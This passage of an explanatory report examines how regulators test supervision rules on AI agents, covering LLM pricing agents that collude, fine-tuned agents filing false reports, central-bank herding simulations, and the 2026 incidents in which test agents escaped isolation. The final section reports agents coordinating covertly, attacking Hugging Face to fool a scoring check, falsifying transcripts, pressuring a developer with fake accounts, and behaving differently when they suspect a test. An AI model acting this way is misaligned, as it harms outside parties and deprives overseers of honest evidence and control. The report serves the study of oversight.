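Dividing the market therefore gains each firm 225 a round. In a single round, each firm would have reason to break the arrangement, because making 22.5 units of its rival's product would earn it about 506 extra. But if the rival then went back to competing in both markets, the first firm would lose 225 in every later round, and after three of them it would have lost more than it gained. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) argues that this expected reaction defines collusion, so high prices alone don't prove it. A tester can check for this reaction by making one simulated firm undercut the other and watching what the other does.

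If the regulator has a 25% chance of detecting the division in any round, a fine $F$ costs a colluding firm an average of $0.25F$ per round. This exceeds the gain of 225 only if the fine is above 900. If the firms instead faced a single 25% chance of being fined for ten rounds of collusion, the fine would have to exceed 9,000.

False alerts also raise the minimum fine. If the regulator wrongly fines competing firms in 5% of rounds, colluding adds only 20 percentage points to a firm's risk of being fined, and the fine has to exceed 225/0.20 = 1,125. A competing firm would then lose an average of about 56 a round to wrongful fines.

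### A public graph of rules

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, built an experiment around the same condition, that the chance of a sanction times its cost should be at least as large as the gain from colluding. They ran a repeated market with two firms and two products, in which language models chose the quantities. The firms couldn't talk to each other, but they could study past results and keep notes. There were three regimes:

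- No governance: each model's instructions were to maximise long-run profit.
- A written prohibition: the prompt also banned collusion, dividing the market and restricting output, and warned that decisions might be monitored.
- Enforced public rules: a program watched the market and imposed sanctions.

The enforced rules form a graph, which the software publishes before the firms make any decisions. A firm can be active, under warning, fined, suspended or credited, which is a short recovery period. Arrows between these states mark every change the rules allow. Each rule specifies whom it binds, what they must do, what evidence triggers it and what consequence follows. Each is therefore a complete supervision rule, unlike the units that Li and colleagues extracted from Beijing's regulations.

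Two programs apply the graph. The Oracle, the detector, uses fixed thresholds and no language model. It checks public market data for four signs: firms changing output together, firms' outputs staying unusually close, one firm dominating a product, and a firm concentrating on one product. If it finds enough evidence, it opens a case. The Controller then checks that the graph allows the proposed change of state, applies the sanction and adds an entry to a permanent log. It can apply only penalties in the graph.

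The first level of fine is 35% of a firm's profit for the round, and the next two are 75% and 100%, with a minimum of $200. In the worked example, where the profit is 2,025 and the chance of detection is 25%, a 35% fine (about 709) is too small to deter collusion, but a 75% fine (about 1,519) is large enough. Firms can earn credits towards a lower fine by behaving better for two consecutive rounds. Every round, each firm receives a notice of its own status, its rival's status and how to recover.

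### Less division of the market

The experiment used three models, GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each played against a copy of itself and against each of the others, which makes six configurations. Each regime had 15 runs per configuration, or 90 in total.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues scored each run from tier 0 (no evidence of collusion) to tier 4 (severe collusion). The mean tier fell from 3.1 without governance to 1.8 under the enforced rules, and the share of runs with severe collusion fell from 50% to 5.6%. The written prohibition had very little effect, with a mean tier of 3.0 and severe collusion in 44% of runs.

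The tiers measure how far the firms have divided the market compared with the Nash equilibrium. The comparison is needed because each firm makes one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50, so some specialisation is efficient. With the demand figures from the earlier experiment that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set out to replicate, a competing firm would make about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, or 64% and 36%. One way to reach the severe tier is to put more than about 84% of output into one product.

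The Controller intervened in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. On average, the first sanction took effect around the fifth round. The Controller refused another 244 requests for suspension because the firms hadn't coordinated for long enough.

### What the tiers can miss

The Oracle checks for concentration and specialisation, the tiers are calculated from them, and firms receive notices to "diversify across commodities". Firms could follow that advice and still collude. If both firms in the worked example made 22.5 units of each product, they would charge 55 and earn 2,025, the same as if they had divided the market, but score tier 0. The Oracle might detect that their outputs were unusually close, but the outputs of two honest firms making 30 units each would be just as close. Byrd's spoofing experiment had the same weakness, because it used one detector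 to train and judge the agents.

The pooled results include profits but not prices. Judging by the profits, "severe" may be too strong a word for the harm to customers. Without governance, the two firms together earned an average of $79,829 per run. Competing firms would together earn about $2,889 a round. A full run lasts at least 25 rounds, since one of the published notices comes from round 25, so competitors would earn at least $72,200 per run. The ungoverned firms therefore earned at most 11% more than competitors would have, while a perfect division of the market would have earned them 25% more. Many of them had apparently split the products but still made more than the most profitable amount.

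It's also unclear how much of the improvement came from the fines. The enforced regime added sanctions, frequent reminders and specific advice at once, while firms under the written prohibition saw the same fixed text every round. Runs with the notices but no fines would isolate the effect of the fines. The experiment also lacked a scripted firm that always competed, which would have shown how often the Oracle raised false alerts.

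Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that a two-firm market leaves out contracts, private information, and firms entering or leaving. They also warn that firms may learn to game fixed thresholds. They want tests with three or more firms, open communication, and a wider range of models.

### The same ban on different models

The average for the written prohibition conceals opposite results. The table gives the mean tier for each configuration:

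| Models running the two firms | No governance | Written prohibition | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 Fast, both | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| GPT-5 Mini, both | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, both | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
| Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |

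A regulator who tested the ban only on Grok-4 Fast might well have adopted it, but GPT-5 Mini colluded more under the same ban than with no rule. With 15 runs per cell, some of these differences may be due to chance, but the enforced rules lowered the tier in all six configurations.

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports a similar split in a game where two firms set prices instead of quantities. The competitive price was $1.47 and a monopolist would have charged about $1.93. A small DeepSeek model charged $1.67 on average when prompted to maximise profit, and $1.90 when also prompted to avoid collusion. Its profits fell because it lost customers at the higher price. An evaluator who looked only at profit would have concluded that the ban worked, even though customers were paying more. The ban worked better on GPT-5.4, a larger and newer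 model.

### When fines are too small

In that experiment, a second copy of the language model acted as a "Warden" and decided how much to fine the firms, but the fines lowered the average price only from $1.67 to $1.64. The apparent conflict with *Institutional AI* may be due to the size of the fines, which were generally just a few per cent of profit. Without fines, the firms earned about 27.4 a round, compared with 22.3 under competition, so around 18% of their profit came from charging more than the competitive price. Fines of a few per cent can't cancel that gain, even if every firm pays them every time.

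In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) used the same pricing game, with DeepSeek-V3.1 as the model, but made the penalty grow with the amount and duration of the overcharge. On an index where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price, the firms averaged 0.57 with no regulator, 0.24 with a written warning and 0.08 with the growing penalty. The agents saw only their reduced profits, not the formula, so the penalty didn't depend on their understanding a rule. Adding a third seller that set random prices around the old competitive level pushed prices below the new competitive benchmark. That may be good for customers, but it is a much bigger intervention than a fine.

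Garra ran each condition only seven times per prompt, so the ranking is tentative. The level of collusion without a regulator also depended on the prompt. The figures above come from a prompt that told agents not to undermine profitability. Another prompt, which said that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, produced an index of −0.17 with no regulator, so a regulator who tested only that prompt would have found no collusion to prevent.

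A weak fine can even reduce compliance. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models buy office supplies under a law that required certified suppliers. The cheapest certified supplier cost $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. When the prompt stated the law without mentioning a penalty, Gemini 3 Flash always complied. When the prompt added that the fine was $2,400 and that an audit was unlikely, the model complied only 34% of the time.

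Breaking the law had become the cheaper choice by the worked example's arithmetic, and the model chose it. Five other models complied every time, with or without the fine. The test involved purchasing, not collusion, but it suggests that a regulator should test a small fine against no fine before announcing one.

### Logging, revising and vetoing prices

A regulator could also intervene before prices take effect. *Oversight is Not Compliance*, a paper by Anto and Vazquez for a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, compared three forms of oversight in a repeated pricing game between two firms. Passive logging recorded the agent's price and let it through, revision gave the agent one chance to reconsider, and the veto blocked the price outright.

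Averaged over three models, the veto reduced excessive pricing about twice as much as revision did. But the best method differed by model:

- Claude Sonnet 4 moved to the competitive price under the veto.
- DeepSeek-Chat V3 moved past the competitive price when asked to revise.
- GPT-5.4 mini stayed above the competitive price under all three methods.

The agents' private notes suggest a reason. DeepSeek treated the regulator's price cap as a target to exceed, while GPT-5.4 mini treated it as a hard limit and priced just below it. Claude's notes treated the cap as something it had discovered about the market. If GPT-5.4 mini stayed under the cap and still overcharged, the cap was presumably above the competitive price. Such a cap blocks the highest prices but still allows firms to overcharge just below it.

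However, the notes did not consistently show how an agent had understood the rule. Anto and Vazquez found the same problem with the agents' public justifications and with a standard form on which agents disclosed their own conduct, though the form was the clearest of the three. A regulator therefore has to look at the prices to know whether a method works on a model.

### Agents that report their competitors

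The Oracle needs complete market data, which a regulator may not have. A regulator could instead let firms' agents report each other. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) tested this in three simulated settings: marketers competing for attention on social media, chatbots competing for users, and fishing companies sharing a lake. The first two had 16 to 64 agents and the lake had 4 to 20. All three had competitors who could gain from each other's removal, though none involved price-fixing.

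Half the agents were bad actors. The researchers had fine-tuned some of them (trained them further) on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations. Others were prompted to win at all costs or, in the most extreme version, to use the reporting system as a weapon.

Under the simplest mechanism, any report removed its target. The fine-tuned bad agents soon filed false reports against honest competitors, although nobody had trained them to. On social media and among the chatbots, good agents disappeared almost as fast as bad ones. On the lake, the same kind of bad agent filed mostly truthful reports, probably because a rival who overfished was taking its fish.

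Ye and Steinhardt then tried four improvements. A small language model could check each report before anyone was removed, and the mechanism could also remove reporters whose claims failed the check. The other two mechanisms gave each agent a reputation. An agent with $v$ valid reports and $f$ false ones had a reputation of

$$\rho = \frac{2+v}{3+v+f}$$

and reports from agents with poor reputations counted for less. This has a loophole, because an agent can mix true and false reports and remain fairly credible. With three of each, its reputation is 5/9, or 0.56, not far below the 0.67 that a new agent starts with. The last mechanism therefore made each false report more costly than the one before. If the first counts as 3, the second as 6 and the third as 9, the same agent's reputation falls to 5/24, or 0.21.

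The table shows how well each mechanism separated bad chatbots from good ones. A score of 1 is no better than chance:

| Mechanism | Fine-tuned bad agents | Agents told to abuse reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone who is reported | 1.10 | 0.74 |
| Check reports first | 1.89 | 1.36 |
| Check, and remove false reporters | 0.72 | 6.83 |
| Weight reports by reputation | 1.41 | 1.62 |
| Reputation with rising penalties | 2.39 | 1.83 |

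Removing false reporters was by far the best mechanism against agents that lied constantly, but the worst against the fine-tuned agents, because it also removed honest agents for occasional mistakes. The mechanism with rising penalties ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and bad actor, so it is the safer choice for a regulator who doesn't know what kind of bad actor to expect.

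All the bad agents in the table came from the same base model, Qwen3-Next-80B, and differed only in their extra training or prompts. Ye and Steinhardt also caution that real agents don't divide neatly into good and bad, and that a clever adversary might attack the model that checks the reports.

### Naming what was tested

A rule that passes on one model may fail on another, and conduct reminders have had mixed effects on trading agents. Test reports should therefore name the models, their versions, any further training and the exact prompts. *Institutional AI* tested three models from 2025, playing in pairs under one schedule of fines, which is too little evidence to conclude that fines reduce collusion among AI firms in general.

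The result should also describe the number and type of other agents in the market. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two patient language-model agents raised prices by 22% and three raised them by 36%, but five raised them by only 3%. Pairing a language model with a Q-learning agent, the trial-and-error type that some of the simulated Nasdaq dealers used, prevented lasting collusion. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found no such benefit from pairing different language models. Whether a mixed market protects customers therefore depends on which types of agents it contains.

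*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* proposes that firms obtain a certificate before letting AI reasoning agents make market decisions. Evaluators would test each agent against various rivals, some colluding and some competing, and keep the tests off the public internet. The certificate would apply to one prompt and lapse if the firm changed that prompt or retrained the model.

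That would deal with changes a firm makes to its own agent, but collusion also depends on the rival's agent. Prices could rise after a competitor switched models even if a firm left its own certified agent unchanged. Neither firm would necessarily know why, so the regulator would have to track which models were competing in the same market.

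## Central banks' simulations of AI agents in financial stress

Central banks worry that AI agents will herd in a crisis, with many traders doing the same thing at the same time. Unlike collusion, which firms engage in for profit, herding happens without any agreement and can leave all the traders worse off. Central banks have no rule against it yet, and they are using synthetic agents to help decide whether they need one.

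That is earlier than the SEC started with tick sizes, when the staff model appeared only after the pilot had begun, but there are few results so far. The Bank of England is working on simulations with Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. They have briefly described their design but don't seem to have published any findings. The European Central Bank (ECB) published the most informative experiment, by a separate team, in May 2026.

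### How sensible decisions add up to a crash

In an invented example, 100 funds hold equal amounts of a bond that trades at £100, and the price drops by 10p whenever one fund sells its holding. A disappointing company report then reduces the bond's true value to £99. If the funds' AI agents interpret the report differently and ten sell, the price falls to £99, matching the true value. If all 100 agents run on the same model with similar prompts and all sell, the price falls to £90.

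Each order in the second case is small and genuine, so controls on single accounts would not block it. Selling may even be the best choice for each fund, because a fund that keeps its bonds while the other 99 sell is left with bonds priced at about £90. If some agents also treat a falling price as bad news in itself, funds with quite different models may sell too.

Human fund managers also herd, but the new concern is that many firms may come to rely on the same few language models. US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr raised similar concerns about trading models in November, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*. He added that agents acting quickly for ordinary bank customers could speed up a bank run, even if every agent had its customer's permission.

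### The "wait and see" dispute

The UK Parliament's Treasury Committee held an inquiry mainly into whether regulators were doing enough about AI in finance, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told the Treasury Committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that point and that its job was to monitor, Les Commons reported for MNI in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

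In its January 2026 report, the Treasury Committee described this as a "wait and see" approach. It said the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority must run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks caused by AI.

Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the description in a letter dated 1 April, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). She pointed to several years of guidance, surveys and meetings with firms. The Bank was also analysing scenarios for how AI might affect the economy, adding AI to its cyber and operational tests, and working with international partners on simulations to learn when trading agents might herd. The Treasury Committee's chair, Meg Hillier, conceded that the Bank was "grasping the nettle to some extent", according to CNA's *Bank of England says it is testing AI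 risks to financial system*, and aimed most of her criticism at the finance ministry.

The Bank was doing more than waiting, but nothing on Breeden's list quite matches the Treasury Committee's request for a stress test of whether real firms could cope with an AI-driven market shock. The scenario analysis helps the Bank choose what its stress tests should cover, and the simulations involve no real firms. Breeden also promised that the Bank would act "when justified" but didn't say what evidence would justify it, so it is hard for outsiders to judge whether the Bank has waited too long.

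The Bank of England's system-wide exploratory scenario would be a suitable exercise for testing AI agents. Banks, insurers and funds work through an imagined crisis over several rounds, learning of each other's actions as they go. The current exercise covers private markets and includes a fall in the value of AI companies, so it treats AI mainly as an investment risk. An unnamed source in Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) said AI turmoil is among the options for the next exercise, but a second source said the Bank had decided nothing. If the Bank chooses AI, it could ask firms to put their own trading agents through the scenario. Those agents would be more realistic than any a central bank builds itself.

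### Project Logos

The Bank is working with the BIS and the Bundesbank on a simulation project called Project Logos. According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), it will create a simulated market with two kinds of portfolio manager, one following fixed rules and the other run by language models. Researchers will compare how the two kinds allocate money under controlled conditions. They want to know how the language models interpret information and respond to constraints over time, and what makes their decisions more or less alike. In the June speech *Agents of change* (2026), Breeden said the aim was to find out which aspects of an agent's design could drive herding.

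The BIS listed the project as ongoing in June, and the partners appear to have published no results by the end of November. The BIS description doesn't name the language models, give the number of agents or explain how prices will respond to their trades. The price response could decide the outcome, as it did in TradeGauntlet's tests of its cap.

The researchers will have to change one feature of the agents at a time to find the cause of herding. They could start with 100 funds that share a model, a prompt and a news feed, then switch half of them to another company's model. In a separate run, they could keep the same model and vary the prompts. If different prompts reduce herding as much as different models do, firms can easily reduce it by varying their prompts. If only different models help, the problem is the small number of suppliers, which no single firm can fix.

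The managers with fixed rules need to be designed just as carefully. If the programmers make them all sell after a 5% fall, they will all sell at once, and almost any language model will look safe by comparison. A fair baseline would use a mixture of the rules that real funds follow.

Central banks probably still have time to run these simulations properly. The July edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) found that trading firms used autonomous AI mainly for research, coding, surveillance and other lower-risk tasks. The Bank expected this to change if AI systems began to beat traditional models in firms' own tests. In a survey that the Bank and the FCA published in October, 80% of respondents to the full questionnaire used agents to support decisions that people controlled, and 46% had agents that could act within set limits. Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy,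 according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The survey covered financial services in general, so it doesn't show how many firms let agents trade.

The Bank has nonetheless sounded more worried since. Its November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) noted that agents had grown more sophisticated since July and that recent incidents showed how hard they were to control, both individually and in groups. The same month, Hall warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

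### Leaving the fund or staying in

The ECB's research bulletin for May 2026 describes a completed experiment on a related problem. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had AI agents play investors in a mutual fund. Each investor decided independently whether to redeem its shares (return them to the fund for cash). Redeeming gave a small but certain return. Staying could pay more, but paid nothing if the fund defaulted.

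The right choice depended on economic fundamentals, a measure of how likely the fund was to default for reasons unrelated to its investors. If fundamentals were weak enough, the fund was insolvent whatever the investors did, and if fundamentals were strong enough, it could survive even if everyone redeemed. Between those two levels, the fund's survival depended on what the investors did, so each investor's best choice was to do the same as the others. Economic theory can't predict whether investors in that range will stay or redeem.

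Some investors were Q-learning programs, which learned by trial and error. The others were language models, which received a description of the situation in a prompt and reasoned about it. Anand and colleagues measured the share of each type that redeemed at different levels of fundamentals:

| Fundamentals | What theory predicts | Q-learning investors | Language-model investors |
|---|---|---|---|
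| Intermediate | Either everyone stays or everyone redeems | All redeemed | Some redeemed and some stayed |
| Strong | Everyone stays | All redeemed | None redeemed |

The Q-learning investors were therefore perfectly coordinated and wrong. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove effect", named after the cat that sits on a hot stove once and then avoids cold ones too. An example with invented payoffs shows how it works. Suppose redeeming always pays £1, while staying pays £2 with a probability of 80% and nothing otherwise. Staying is worth £1.60 on average, so it is clearly the better choice. The program keeps an estimate, Q, of that value, and after each attempt it moves the estimate some fraction α of the way towards the latest payoff, r:

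$$Q_{\text{new}} = Q_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(r - Q_{\text{old}})$$

If α is 0.5 and the estimate is correctly £1.60, a single default reduces it to £0.80. Redeeming then looks better, so the program redeems. Because it no longer receives payoffs from staying, it cannot correct the mistake unless its programmer makes it try staying occasionally. With a smaller α, it takes a longer run of defaults to produce the same result.

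This failure may be easier to fix than it looks. A real investor who has left a fund can still look up how it performed afterwards. A program trained on the returns it missed after leaving, as well as on those it earned, should learn that staying usually pays. Anand and colleagues cite an estimate that machine-learning algorithms account for 60% to 70% of share trading in major markets, but those algorithms may not learn as narrowly as the ones in the experiment.

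The language models' problem was instead that, at intermediate levels of fundamentals, copies of the same model with the same instructions formed different beliefs about what the other investors would do. Anand and colleagues found this by having a language model read each investor's written reasoning and record the belief behind its decision. Such reasoning can be unreliable, as the trading and pricing experiments showed, but here it fits the decisions fairly well. As fundamentals improved, more investors expected the others to stay, and fewer redeemed.

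These investors did not all act alike even though they shared one model, which counts against the simplest version of the central banks' concern. But the prompt gave them no reason to prefer one belief to another. In a real crisis, a falling price or an alarming headline might give every agent the same reason to sell.

Anand and colleagues then gave each investor its own slightly inaccurate reading of the fundamentals. The language models' beliefs became more similar, and the models took the same action. Different readings can bring investors' beliefs closer together because an investor with an encouraging reading can infer that the others probably have encouraging ones too. The Q-learning investors ignored the readings and behaved as before.

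Anand and colleagues present the private readings as a possible remedy for the language models' poor coordination. But a regulator might not welcome better coordination, because the agents could also run together when the readings are bad, even though that run would be easier to predict. A test of this kind should therefore record how closely the agents agree, which action they agree on, and whether the fundamentals justified it.

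The game can't show whether AI would make runs more common than they are today, because it compares two kinds of software with each other, not with human investors. Anand and colleagues believe the framework also applies to bank runs and attacks on currencies. They suggest that financial stability may require circuit breakers, which pause trading after a sharp fall, but their experiment didn't include one.

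### What would justify a trading halt

Breeden has suggested using simulations to explore guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. These guardrails would respond to the state of the market rather than to a single order.

Suppose the exchange in the bond example stops trading for 15 minutes once the price has fallen by 5%. After 50 funds have sold, the price is £95 and the halt begins. If the agents at the other 50 funds only reread the same report during the halt, they will sell as soon as trading resumes, and the price will still reach £90. The halt helps only if something changes before trading resumes, such as a manager overruling an agent or a new buyer noticing that the bond is worth £99. Halts would therefore probably appear useless in a simulation without human managers and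 outside buyers, and would always appear to work in one with unlimited eager buyers.

The halt should also interrupt as few justified falls as possible. If the company's troubles really have reduced the bond's value to £90, the same halt traps investors who need cash and keeps the price too high. The exchange can't tell from prices alone whether a fall is justified. In a simulation, the tester can, because the tester sets the bond's true value, as in the Nasdaq model. The tester can then count, across all runs, how many crashes the halt reduced and how many justified falls it interrupted.

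The agents should know about the trading halt before the test begins. If they expect trading to stop after a 5% fall, they may hurry to sell at 4%, so the rule could start the rush it was supposed to prevent. Language models can read about the halt in their prompts, but Q-learning agents have to train with it in place to learn to anticipate it.

Many exchanges already have circuit breakers, so a simulation would also have to show that a special halt for AI works better than the existing kind. One option is to halt only the AI agents and let people keep trading. The exchange would then have to know which orders come from agents, and the Bank asked in July whether regulators have enough visibility to monitor and contain what such systems do collectively. An agents-only halt would also remove any agents that were buying, and the price could fall further if they were supplying much of the market's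 liquidity.

### Limits on what agents aim for

Breeden also proposes building public policy objectives into the agents, so that an agent would weigh the effect of its trades on the market as well as its own profit. Byrd similarly reduced a trading agent's reward for behaviour that looked like spoofing.

In the bond example, a fund that sells early, at about £99, avoids a loss of £9 on each of its 1,000 bonds, or £9,000 in total. Its sale also lowers the price by 10p for the other 99 funds, which costs them £9,900 if they all still hold their bonds. If the agent's objective counts that cost with a weight of λ, selling is worth

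$$9{,}000 - 9{,}900\lambda$$

The agent keeps its bonds only if the weight λ is above about 0.91. But a weight that high would also stop the ordinary selling that should bring the price down to £99. A fund that sells at £100, before the price settles at £99, gains only £1,000, far less than the penalty of about £9,000, so the bond would stay overpriced. A tester could look for a weight that prevents most crashes while letting prices respond to news, though there may not be one.

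It is also unclear how to give such an objective to a language model, which follows a prompt and has no numerical reward while it trades. The regulator would have to put the objective into words, and those words, like TradeGauntlet's conduct reminder, might work on one model and not on another.

Firms also have little reason to adopt the limit voluntarily. If 99 funds sell and one keeps its bonds for the good of the market, that fund has to explain a paper loss of about £9,000 to its clients. A simulation in which every agent has the new objective would therefore overstate how well a voluntary scheme would work. The tester should also run the simulation with only a tenth or half of the agents given the objective, to see how many firms would have to take part to stop the price from collapsing.

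## The 2026 incidents in which AI agents crossed the limits of their tests

The synthetic traders, firms and investors described so far could act only inside their simulations, such as by submitting an order or a price. In July 2026, AI agents with far more freedom attacked real computer systems during tests at OpenAI and at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. Both organisations were measuring hacking ability, but a test of a supervision rule that uses capable agents can also fail if the agents reach real systems, or if they recognise the test and behave differently because of it.

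### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. The agent proves it succeeded by retrieving a hidden string of characters called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in parallel, and many ran for days. It meant to keep them isolated from each other and from the internet.

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

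Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could complete. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the benchmark's paper, and they believed a scoring program would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the benchmark had no such check, so the agents could have passed by handing in the flags.

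The agents believed they were under a rule with a clear condition, evidence and response, and many began falsifying the evidence. METR found that at least 20% expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, though all the falsifications METR found were small trials. If a rule relies on a log that the agent can alter, a capable agent may find altering the log easier than complying.

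The agents also recognised that the attack was outside their task. A few refused to take part, and one dropped a plan to email a dataset's owner after another agent objected. But over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board joined in. In its search, METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

These counts are approximate. METR had six days on OpenAI's premises to review about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models under investigation, and METR says it can't rule out that the model misled it.

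### What it cost and who noticed

According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. They then gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The incident didn't affect OpenAI's customer data or products, but the company locked away the research model and delayed training. In late August, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold.

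The incident also spoiled the test. A thousand runs count as a thousand separate results only if the agents work separately, and testing agents that share discoveries shows little about what one agent could do alone. The same problem could affect a collusion experiment like the one in *Institutional AI*, where the simulated firms weren't supposed to talk to each other. If they had found a way to do so, the experiment would no longer have measured tacit collusion.

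In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and the security team's repair incidentally erased the messages. The leaders handling the repair didn't know about the message board, and the tests resumed. The agents had a new board by 8 July and were running code on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, six days before an alert at OpenAI led its staff to the cause. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI accepts that some should have prompted an earlier response.

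OpenAI had detectors that scan a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it hadn't switched them on for these tests. OpenAI says the current version of the detectors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be optimistic, since OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring. Byrd's spoofing detector had a similar advantage when it assessed agents trained against it.

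### The UK institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute's incident was smaller, and no barrier failed, because the test gave agents internet access by design. The institute ran a single hacking challenge 122 times. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations (Constellation Research, *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*). Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The institute tested seven models under deliberately permissive conditions, with the usual filters against hacking turned off (Lagonsin, 2026, *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*).

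In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The developer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The institute then had to search around 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests for similar behaviour it might have missed.

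Anthropic has described four other incidents in which the testers were wrong about the tests' boundary. An outside partner had built the tests, and Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected to the open internet. An agent in that position may attack a real company while treating it as part of the simulation.

### Does the model know it is a test?

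Even when the boundary holds, a test can mislead if the model picks up signs that it is being tested. If a new model attacks less often than an old one, the overall attack rate can't show whether it is better behaved in general or behaves well only when it picks up signs that it is being watched.

Suppose a model suspects a test in a share *s* of its runs. If it attacks at the rate $a_1$ in those runs and $a_0$ in the others, its overall attack rate is

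$$a = s\,a_1 + (1-s)\,a_0$$

A newer model can attack less often in tests than an older one and still be no safer when it thinks the situation is real. In an invented example, the older model never suspects a test and attacks in 12 of 100 runs, while the newer one suspects a test in 60 of its 100 runs and attacks in only five. If all five attacks occurred in the 40 runs where the newer model suspected nothing, its attack rate in those runs is 12.5%, compared with the older model's 12%.

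The overall rate of 5% could also overstate the danger, because a model that suspects a test may attack more freely if it expects no one to get hurt. If all five attacks came from the 60 runs in which the newer model suspected a test, it never attacked when it believed the situation was real. Its attack rate in the other 40 runs, which matter most, could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 12.5%.

Sorting the runs by whether the model's stated reasoning mentions a test helps, but a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. The runs may also differ in other ways, such as how tempting the attack was. A better experiment would keep the opportunity to attack the same and vary only how artificial the setting looks. Testers could then compare the results with any records from ordinary use.

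### What changed afterwards

By late August, OpenAI required its reasoning monitors to run whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in trial-and-error training or evaluations. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a supervision rule for the test itself, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. OpenAI also began to reward models for reporting a broken task or stopping safely, instead of only for finishing. The UK institute said it would add real-time monitoring and finer network controls.

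OpenAI's first round of repairs wasn't enough. After July, it cut back the connections to the internet but kept some for purposes such as logging and authentication. In September, an agent system in training reached an outside company's chatbot from what was supposed to be an offline environment, and the company paused training of its most advanced models. When OpenAI set AI agents to attack its own defences, they found weaknesses in almost all of the services it had left connected, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

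OpenAI then removed all live internet access from the training of its frontier models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that teams of its strongest models now continually try to escape the containment or to contact agents they should be isolated from. A model must also pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

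In July, the agents were inside Hugging Face for two days, and inside OpenAI's own systems for longer, before anyone at OpenAI knew there was something to halt. The halt system is useful, but slow shutdown wasn't the main problem. A 35-second stop depends on a detector to raise the alarm and a person or program with the authority to act on it.

### What a test environment should document

Singh and colleagues published their framework for AI sandboxes in June, a month before these incidents. They sort test settings into five overlapping types: simulations, regulatory sandboxes, digital twins (models linked to a real machine or process), security ranges (in which testers stage attacks) and agent-based environments (in which software agents use tools, websites or other programs). A test that combines types also has risks from the connections between them. ExploitGym combined a security range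 with an agent-based environment.

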